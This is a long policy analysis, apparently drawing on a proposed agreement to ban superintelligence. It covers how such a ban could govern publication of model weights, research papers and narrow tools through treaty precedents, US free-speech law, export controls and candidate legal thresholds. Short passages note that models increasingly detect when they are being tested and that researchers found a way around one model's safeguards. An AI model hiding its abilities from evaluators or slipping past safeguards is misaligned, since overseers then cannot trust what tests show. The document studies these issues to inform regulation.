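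MIRI's draft restricts research that would undermine verification, which could include searching for flaws in monitoring equipment. Banning that search would be a mistake, because the manufacturer needs to find the flaws before a hostile government does. A better rule would let outside researchers look for flaws but require them to report privately, so that the manufacturer can fix each one before anyone publishes it. They could report through the draft's secure channels for restricted discoveries. When a tool searches for flaws in ordinary software, the danger is cybercrime, so a superintelligence ban has no reason to regulate it.

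### A chip-design tool

A chip-design tool helps engineers arrange a chip's components so that the chip runs faster or uses less electricity. Even if the tool can do nothing else, it could help people build AI by making computation cheaper. MIRI's draft exempts research on specific applications, which seems to include software for laying out chips, but it also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Negotiators would have to decide which provision prevails when an engineer uses a permitted tool for a restricted purpose.

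Better chips weaken a ban differently from better training methods. The draft measures training runs by the computation they use and clusters by the computation they can do, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two, and an owner could keep only eight of them outside a monitored facility. The legal limits would stay the same, but breaking them would become cheaper and easier to hide. Scher and colleagues note that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same performance. If new chips needed a tenth of the electricity, a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw about as much electricity as 1,000 do now, and inspectors might miss it. They would still have other clues, such as sales records and informants.

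A restriction on use could work fairly well here, because a chip design has little value until a factory makes the chip. TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell AI chips from smartphone chips by features such as their large, fast memory. A design tool's supplier could serve phone makers but refuse work on AI chips, and factory inspectors could look for any it missed. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring semiconductor companies rather than individual engineers, partly because the main hardware companies employ around a million people.

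Publishing a chip-design tool's weights would remove the supplier's control but leave the inspectors' control in place. There is therefore more reason for a ban to restrict chip-design tools than theorem provers, but it need only restrict tools that substantially improve AI chips. If a country outside the agreement built its own advanced factories, the case for keeping such tools private would become much stronger.

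### Do general models make the exemption pointless?

An exemption for narrow tools may protect less than it seems to, because general models now do a lot of work that once required a specialised program. Security teams can use Mythos to find flaws, and a hospital can adapt a general model to read scans. If general models were frozen, people could keep using the ones they already had. But where a general model is the best tool for a job, a mathematician or doctor who wanted a better one would have to wait until someone built a specialised replacement.

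This objection is stronger in software security than in biology. General models have become very good at finding software flaws, but biologists still rely on specialised tools, and NTI found in spring 2026 that protein-design tools were continuing to improve. The agents that the Frontier Model Forum describes mostly operate such tools rather than replace them. An exemption would therefore preserve a good deal in biology, but perhaps not much in security.

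Supporters of an exemption can reply that a ban would renew demand for narrow systems. Today, a company that spends two years building a program to check contracts risks losing its customers to the next general model. Under a ban, general models would stop improving, so the company could expect its program to keep its value. Many AI researchers would also need new jobs, and they could build narrow systems by using all of MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP allowance on one subject or by adapting an existing open-weight model within the lower limit on post-training. Narrow systems would probably replace some of the lost progress, but they would work less well for jobs that need broad knowledge, such as diagnosing a patient who describes several unrelated symptoms.

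A boom in narrow research would carry its own risk, because methods can spread from one field to all the others. The transformer began as a better way to translate between languages, and reviewers could easily have approved the paper that introduced it as research on a specific application. Reviewers would need to judge a trained tool separately from the method behind it, since a translation program may be harmless while its design could improve every general model. The two are hard to separate completely, because published weights reveal the network's structure. A tool built on a new design would therefore need a review before publication, even if it only translated, while one built in a familiar way could be published immediately.

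## Can the law forbid publication and transfer?

Reviewing a tool before publication is useful only if a government can lawfully stop someone from publishing it. Governments have long controlled who may receive weapons and the materials for making them. They have much less power over information, especially in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based and the First Amendment protects speech. Weights and code are hard to classify legally because they are both information and working parts of a machine.

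### What weapons treaties forbid states to hand over

Three treaties restrict transferring weapons as well as making them: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

| | NPT, Article I | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Biological Weapons Convention, Article III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The five recognised nuclear powers | Every member | Every member |
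| Finished weapons | No transfer to anyone | No transfer to anyone | No transfer to anyone |
| Ingredients | A separate article lets uranium, plutonium and related equipment go to non-nuclear states only under safeguards | Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they serve a permitted purpose | Germs and toxins count if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification |
| Help | None to non-nuclear states seeking a bomb | None to anyone, for any forbidden activity | None to states or international organisations seeking such weapons |
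| Publication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The treaties' clauses on assistance differ in whom they cover. American help with British warheads does not break Article I of the NPT, because Britain is already a recognised nuclear power. The biological convention forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance does not cover individuals or private groups. The UN Security Council filled much of that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the spread of these weapons to terrorists and other private actors.

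The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a rule on enabling material. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. An ink factory may buy it, but someone who buys it to make mustard gas already has a chemical weapon under the treaty. So states can agree to control an ingredient that has innocent uses. But a chemical supplier knows who is buying and how much, which helps reveal the purpose. A developer who posts weights online doesn't know who will download them, and the quantity doesn't help reveal the purpose because anyone with one copy can make more.

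The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on also wouldn't detect the copying of a model, because the original file stays where it was. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh what a reactor operator holds to see whether any is missing. Germs are a better comparison for AI models, since a laboratory can grow as many as it likes from one sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, partly for this reason, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining.

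All three treaties also encourage members to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. Scientists published the genome of the smallpox virus in the 1990s, and the members of the biological convention have not treated this as a breach. If negotiators want an AI treaty to cover public posting, they should say so in the text, because "transfer" suggests a particular recipient. They should not depend on a lawyer's argument that publishing a bomb design "assists" every state that reads it.

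A treaty also would not free the American government from the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no treaty can override the rights the Constitution guarantees, and lawyers generally accept this. When the United States ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it declined to be bound by an article against war propaganda where it would restrict protected speech. It might have to do the same with an AI treaty that banned publishing research.

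### The "born secret" rule

The United States has already made a whole field of knowledge secret by law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are secret unless the government declassifies them. This includes ideas that a private citizen works out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it.

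In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

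The case for restricting a paper on cheaper training is very similar. Publishing the paper would not create a superintelligence either, but it might save someone years of failed experiments.

*United States v. The Progressive* is a weak precedent because the trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the appeals court never decided whether the injunction or the born-secret rule was constitutional. About six months after the injunction, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then gave up, and the appeals court dismissed the case. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls it the only case in which a court has squarely addressed born secrets.

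Judges are otherwise very reluctant to stop publication in advance, which American lawyers call a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the test for a ban on AI research papers. The test comes from Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined. The Court itself held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Still, a lawyer defending such a ban would have to expect a standard about this strict.

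A method that makes training 20% cheaper would hardly meet the standard for a prior restraint. Other people would have to read the paper, obtain chips and combine the method with many others before anything terrible happened, so the damage would not be immediate. Judge Warren also knew that hydrogen bombs worked, whereas Mark and Scher concede that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They also concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

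Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, so the warning comes from someone who wants research restrictions to survive in court. Congress could improve the restrictions' chances by limiting them to a few kinds of method and stating the evidence of danger in the law. It could also punish authors after publication instead of seeking injunctions beforehand. Courts object somewhat less to later punishment, but it would come too late to keep a method secret.

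### Code as speech

The leading cases on software concern encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption programs as weapons under its export rules. Anyone who posted one on the internet needed a licence, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both.

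Bernstein won in the trial court and, in 1999, before three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the appeals judges protected Snuffle's source code because cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never ruled, because the government relaxed the export rules. The opinion that made "code is speech" a slogan in Silicon Valley therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

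*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent, but only in the states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, because the rules had changed in the meantime.

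The next year another appeals court showed that this protection may achieve little. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for decoding copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Courts would probably treat a training program similarly. It is speech when a researcher publishes it to explain a method, and a government that wanted to restrict it would have to show that it was concerned with the program's use.

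### The bird flu papers

Governments can sometimes influence publication without going to court. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a board advising the American government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details needed to repeat the work out of the teams' papers. The board had no power to compel the journals. It changed its advice after reviewing revised versions in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

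One difficulty was getting the missing details to the scientists who needed them. Export rules generally exempt published information but not information sent privately to selected foreigners, so it was legally simpler to publish the details to everyone than to send them to a few hundred flu specialists. A country that wants researchers to share sensitive AI results within a vetted group would need to provide for this in advance.

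The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed it, but an appeals court set that ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds. So the Dutch courts never settled whether export law can cover a scientific manuscript.

The episode mainly shows how much governments depend on funding to control research. Both teams had American public money, and the government later attached stricter conditions to such grants and stopped paying for some of the work. It could do the same to university AI laboratories, but it has much less influence over companies that pay for their own research.

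### Are weights speech?

No American court has decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it generally doesn't. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even a skilled engineer can't understand a model's billions of weights by reading them, and their main use is to make a computer do something. In an example he borrows from Orin Kerr, another law professor, handing someone a padlock may be the best way to show how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

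Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with one another. They liken weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say the *Bernstein* judges denied object code protection. This overstates the ruling, because the judges expressly left object code undecided, as Rozenshtein points out.

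Lawyers on the other side tend to start with a model's output. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's objectives. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that courts should apply their most demanding test to such regulations. Both papers rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left such choices to an AI.

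These arguments are fairly persuasive about a model's answers but not very persuasive about its weights, because people can receive the answers through a website without downloading anything. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to use models and notes that most of them never handle the weights themselves.

The argument from science is stronger. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned the government in a comment that restrictions on open models might have to be narrower to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT 2024). A joint comment it led with Mozilla added that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. Researchers do study weights as data, for example to find out how open models refuse requests. Rozenshtein replies that most people who download weights want to run them. That is true, but a court could still require the government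 to accommodate researchers.

A ban would probably be easier to defend in court if it restricted weights rather than papers. MIRI's draft, however, forbids publishing some research and has no specific rule against releasing weights. A limit stated in FLOP also has a legal advantage, because it applies to a model regardless of what the model outputs. A ban on papers about efficient training restricts speech based on its subject, and courts are most suspicious of such rules.

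### If a court did treat a release as speech

Courts could uphold a licensing system for releases even if they treated model weights as speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required when officials must approve speech in advance: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The government would need to show only that the rule substantially served an important interest, unless the rule depended on a model's message, in which case it would have to be narrowly written and serve a compelling interest.

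Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the harder test. A human rights group wanted to teach members of two designated terrorist organisations to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a law against this, although nobody had shown that the lessons would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher infer that a court might also accept limits on releasing models to prevent harms that are still speculative, and they expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control.

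The case supports a rule on transfer much better than one on publication. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given to a foreign terrorist group or coordinated with one, and that people remained free to write and speak independently. Sending weights or training code to a laboratory known to be building a superintelligence resembles helping such a group, while posting them for everyone is closer to independent speech.

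A federal law on bomb-making instructions makes a similar distinction. It prohibits teaching someone to make an explosive only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one, so it does not cover publishing the same instructions without that intent or knowledge. A ban on superintelligence could copy this rule with fairly little legal risk, but the rule would not cover a laboratory that published a dangerous method in good faith.

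### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. It was the first American export control written specifically for weights. The rule required a licence to send certain weights abroad if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times MIRI's limit. It did not apply to published weights.

The exemption could let a company that needs a licence to send its weights to one foreign office avoid the requirement by posting them for the whole world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, calls the problem effectively unsolvable because nobody can control weights once they are public and free-speech law impedes restrictions. That is a good reason not to chase existing copies, but a government could still regulate the first publication.

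The United States already restricts the online posting of files for 3-D printed guns. The State Department long claimed the power to stop people from posting them. In 2016 an appeals court let it keep doing so while a lawsuit continued, partly because files posted even briefly would remain on foreign websites forever. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. By 2021 the State Department had given up control of the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D. Tex. 2023), and the Commerce Department took over. Commerce's rules usually exempt published material, but they don't exempt gun files that are ready to load into a machine. A similar rule could cover model weights that are ready to run without covering papers about them.

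The Trump administration never enforced the January 2025 rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, but the text seems to have remained in the regulations for at least a year afterwards. Many writers say the rule was rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) also calls the licence requirement for weights unenforced.

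### The order against Fable and Mythos

The same administration went much further on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

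Officials had heard that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might let criminals use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create that power through a law with clear and fair procedures.

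On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew all of the order's controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. So no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

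Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends private letters of this kind to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one against all foreigners.

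It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over such use, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power. The government could reply that customers can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. This is a real danger, but the Harvard essay finds the argument weak in law, because the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

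Existing export law is therefore poorly suited to a ban. It applies most clearly when a company sends private weights to a foreign recipient, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. It is doubtful that the law covers online services, and the law mostly exempts publication, which spreads a model furthest. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic still had the only lawful copies and chose to comply.

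Another drawback of governing by private letter is that a series of such decisions could become a general rule in practice before the public has had a chance to comment, a concern Hoefer (2026) raises in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. That would be a poor way to introduce a ban that might last for decades.

### Laws on releasing models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets developers publish weights but attaches conditions. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on those models. The act waives these duties if the developer publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

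The waiver doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5 both used less, so the presumption would not cover either, but the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall has little effect once thousands of people have copies. The act does not regulate the publication of research methods.

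In the United States, proposals in Congress have moved from disclosure towards a power to block releases. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to publish their risk assessments before releasing a model. Independent auditors would check every six months that each company was following its own safety plan. The requirements would expire after three years.

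The Senate plan is stronger and would let the government stop the release of models it considers unsafe. In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand evidence that they were taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test their models, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

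This would supply a clear grant of power from Congress and a route to the courts, both of which the June order lacked. Mark and Scher think an agency would need new legislation anyway, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to decide major questions itself. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether "release" included posting weights or who would have to prove that a model was unsafe. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

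The Sanders and Casar bill also depends on the word "deploy", which it does not define. Both bills would be easier to enforce and to defend in court if they explicitly mentioned publishing weights.

Some lawyers want the courts to settle this question before Congress does. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks which cases would best establish that creating, distributing and using advanced AI are protected expression. If such a case succeeded, Congress could still limit training runs but would have much more trouble limiting releases.

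### Could anyone enforce the rule?

A government would find it much easier to prevent the first publication of a strong model than to remove copies later. Only a few companies can train such models, and most of them already keep their best weights private. They also have offices, bank accounts and staff, so a government could enforce the law against them with fines and prison sentences.

After a model is published, the authorities would have to turn to the websites that host its files. American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal charges, so Congress could make it a crime to knowingly host a forbidden model. Large sites such as Hugging Face would probably remove the model within hours, which would make it harder to find and would stop most businesses from using it.

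A legal ban would not remove an already published model from the internet. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in a little over an hour on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. File-sharing networks let users copy it directly from each other, so there is no central site to close. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on such a network, and they stayed available despite Meta's requests to remove copies.

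Countries outside the agreement are a harder problem. A developer there could publish a model on a local website, and people in member countries could reach it even if their governments blocked the address. China matters most, because its developers publish so many of the leading open models. Without China, a rule on American publishers would mostly send customers to Chinese models. If China joined, as MIRI assumes in its draft, the agreement would cover nearly everyone now able to publish a leading model. Members could then pressure the remaining countries by refusing to sell them chips.

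Opponents can fairly ask why a government should restrict honest people with a rule that a determined thief can defeat. The answer depends on how long the rule would work. Suppose five companies keep strong models private, and each has a 5% chance every year of losing its weights to someone who posts them. If the chances are independent, the probability that none leaks in a given year is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

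and the average wait for the first leak is 1 / (1 − 0.77), or about 4.4 years. At a 20% chance for each company, the average wait falls to 1.5 years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example gives a sense of what a delay is worth. A developer who obeyed MIRI's training limit might need between 1.8 and 3.8 years to match GPT-5. A rule that kept a comparably advanced model private for four years would therefore achieve most of what it could, while one that lasted 18 months would achieve much less. Better security at the companies might matter as much as the penalties.

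A thief may also keep the weights instead of posting them. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has little reason to share it with rivals. Such a theft is still a serious failure, because a government is more likely than a hobbyist to own thousands of chips, but it gives the model to far fewer people than publication would.

Secrecy may have delayed a weapons programme before. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made faulty measurements, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mattered to the German project. The secret was also easier to keep because only a handful of scientists had to agree not to publish.

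A restriction is much harder to justify once the material is public. In the 1980s the British government obtained court orders to stop newspapers printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified at first but violated free expression after the book went on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. The same reasoning would favour strict penalties for the first person to publish a strong private model, but would make it hard to justify punishing everyone who later downloaded it. A government might still forbid companies to host or sell the model, since that would at least make it less convenient to use.

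## Where could the line be drawn?

A law that punishes people for publishing something dangerous has to define in advance what counts as dangerous. Five kinds of rule could do this. Each resembles a provision in an existing law or proposal, though no country has adopted any of them in exactly the words below.

1. **Computation.** Nobody may publish or transfer a model's weights if its training took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. The total includes the training of any earlier model that the developer started from.
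2. **Capability.** Nobody may publish or transfer a model that does better on official tests than every model already public when the ban began. The testers may first spend up to 10²² FLOP on further training and add any public agent software, because a recipient could foreseeably do the same.
3. **Contribution.** Nobody may publish or transfer anything that would let its recipients build a forbidden system with at most half the computation they would need if they used only public material.
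4. **Knowing assistance.** Nobody may give material, access or help to a project that they know is building a forbidden system. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing.
5. **Controlled list.** Nobody may publish or transfer an item on a regulator's published list without a licence.

### Who would have to prove what

The computation rule is the easiest to apply. A prosecutor has to prove only how large the training run was, which the data centre's records will usually show. A developer can work out before training starts whether the run would break the rule.

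Under the capability rule, the developer has to submit the model for testing and show that it stays below the capability limit. The developer learns the result only after training, when it may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. A model that passes should stay lawful even if somebody later finds a better way to modify it.

The contribution rule requires the regulator to prove how much computation the item saves, and therefore to estimate what people could have done without it. Developers often measure savings in their own experiments, but they can't be sure a saving will be the same in a much larger run, and some would find out only years after publishing.

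If the ban covers only knowing assistance, a prosecutor has to prove that the project was building a forbidden system and that the defendant knew it. Developers can tell at once whether the rule covers them, because it depends on what they know. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, lacks this protection because its clause against assisting or sharing Banned research does not mention knowledge.

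With a list, the regulator has to justify each entry when adding it, and a prosecutor then has to show only that an item matches. If the entries are precise, developers can check for themselves whether an item is covered. China's proposed export catalogue of October 2026 mixes precise and imprecise tests. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the catalogue's thresholds for models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A developer can know the first two numbers before training, but not the ranking. Under a ban, a ranking might also keep the same ten models controlled for decades if no stronger ones arrived, however many people already had copies.

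### The same eight cases under each rule

The table makes a few assumptions. A company trained the new model before the ban and kept it private, because training it afterwards would normally be illegal. The interpretability tool helps researchers see how a model reaches its answers, and what they learn also lets them halve the cost of training. The regulator's list covers the strongest private models, software for training across scattered sites, and safety tools known to improve training.

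This section judges whether a rule covers "too much" or "too little" by assuming that a ban should cover enabling material, stopping releases that bring a forbidden system much nearer and allowing the rest. Someone who wants to ban only training runs would not see a gap in a rule that allows a paper to be published.

| Case | Computation | Capability | Contribution | Knowing assistance | Controlled list |
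|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Forbidden (too much) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New open-weight model above the training limit | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the tests work | Probably forbidden | Allowed (too little) | Forbidden |
| Paper that cuts training computation threefold | Allowed (too little) | Allowed (too little) | Forbidden | Allowed (too little) | Allowed until listed (too little) |
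| Library for training across home computers | Allowed (too little) | Allowed (too little) | Allowed (too little) | Allowed (too little) | Forbidden |
| Agent framework | Allowed | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protein-structure model | Allowed, unless very large | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Interpretability tool that also improves training | Allowed (too little) | Allowed (too little) | Forbidden (too much) | Allowed (too little) | Licence for safety researchers |
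| Weights handed privately to a government evaluator | Forbidden (too much) | Forbidden (too much) | Forbidden (too much) | Allowed | Allowed with a licence |

The computation rule would prohibit sharing any model above the limit, even one whose weights are already public. A student who reposted gpt-oss-120B, for example, would break the law without giving anyone anything new. An exemption for models that were public when the ban began would fix this.

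A ban that covers only knowing assistance has the opposite weakness. A company that releases a powerful new model to everyone is not knowingly helping any particular project, so it commits no offence even if someone running a secret project downloads it an hour later.

The first two rules don't cover the threefold paper because they apply only to models. The list doesn't cover it either, at least at first, because a regulator can't list a method that nobody has invented. The regulator could list a whole category, such as methods that halve the cost of training, but that entry would be the same as the contribution rule.

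The contribution rule has a serious flaw, because it misses the library for home computers. Training across many homes takes at least as much computation as training in a data centre, so by the rule's measure the library contributes nothing. The library is dangerous because inspectors can't see the training. Suppose 10,000 home computers are each a tenth as fast as an H100 chip and lose three-quarters of their speed to slow connections. Together they would do the work of 250 H100s, nearly sixteen times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. A better contribution rule would also count how much unmonitored computing power a tool makes usable. A list handles this case more easily, since a regulator can describe what the software does. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on efficient distributed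 training, so a list entry would restrict less with each year of delay.

None of the five rules would normally restrict agent frameworks or protein models. But the computation rule would cover a very large biological model, and the contribution rule might forbid an agent framework that made AI research much cheaper. Forbidding such a framework would probably be right.

Three rules would stop a developer from giving weights to a government evaluator. This is a particular problem for the capability rule, which depends on official testing. Testers could instead work on the developer's own machines, or the law could exempt approved evaluators. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group had them, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Scher and colleagues propose running tests at the coalition's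 own facilities or in monitored data centres, and giving a government access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees.

The list does best in the table mainly because the table assumes a competent regulator. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls this the closest precedent for controlling a category of software across many countries. Security researchers complained that the wording covered tools and information they needed to report flaws, and the members added exemptions in 2017. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes banning specific lines of algorithmic research, and whoever drafted that ban would also have to describe the dangerous work without including closely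 related work.

### Computation thresholds against capability thresholds

Much recent writing on AI regulation compares the first two rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the main reasons to prefer computation: people can estimate it before a model exists, there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a high threshold burdens only a few companies, each once or twice a year.

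That advantage fades if the threshold stays fixed while the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A ban would prevent most of that growth, but MIRI's limit is ten times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold at that level as the most cautious option, but one that may create unnecessary burdens.

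The bigger problem is that a model can be dangerous without much training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get leading capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model use far more computation while it runs. The computation rule partly covers the first three, because it counts the training of earlier models, but it doesn't cover the fourth. The paper also found that none of the existing threshold laws it compared imposes any duty on running a model.

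A capability rule would cover all four in principle, but it depends on tests that nobody fully trusts. Scher points out that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are increasingly able to detect tests. A good score proves that a model has an ability, but testers may miss other abilities it has. If developers had to prove that a model could never exceed the capability limit, they could release almost nothing. If the government had to prove that it could, some dangerous models would get through. A fixed set of tests, with a fixed budget for modifying the model, is a compromise that will sometimes be wrong.

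The line also depends on which modifications count, and a rule would have to limit them. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, if it could substantially help build a model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This definition makes sense as a warning to governments that want to keep their options open, but as a rule for releases it could cover nearly every strong coding model, since somebody might be able to turn it into a better AI researcher.

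Some definitions compare a model with its rivals instead of setting a fixed level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes auditing general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This suits a fast-moving industry, but it would fail under a ban. Once the best model had stayed the same for a year, the definition would no longer cover models even slightly weaker than it. A ban therefore has to tie the level to a date, as the capability rule above does.

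Another approach combines several measures. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, propose sorting high-risk models into legal tiers with a score:

R = α · log₁₀(C) + β · D + γ · A

C is the model's computational scale, D is the sensitivity of its data, and A is its autonomy. The constants α, β and γ set how much each counts. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, R falls by 2α even though the danger is the same. The formula also looks more objective than it is, because somebody has to choose the three constants.

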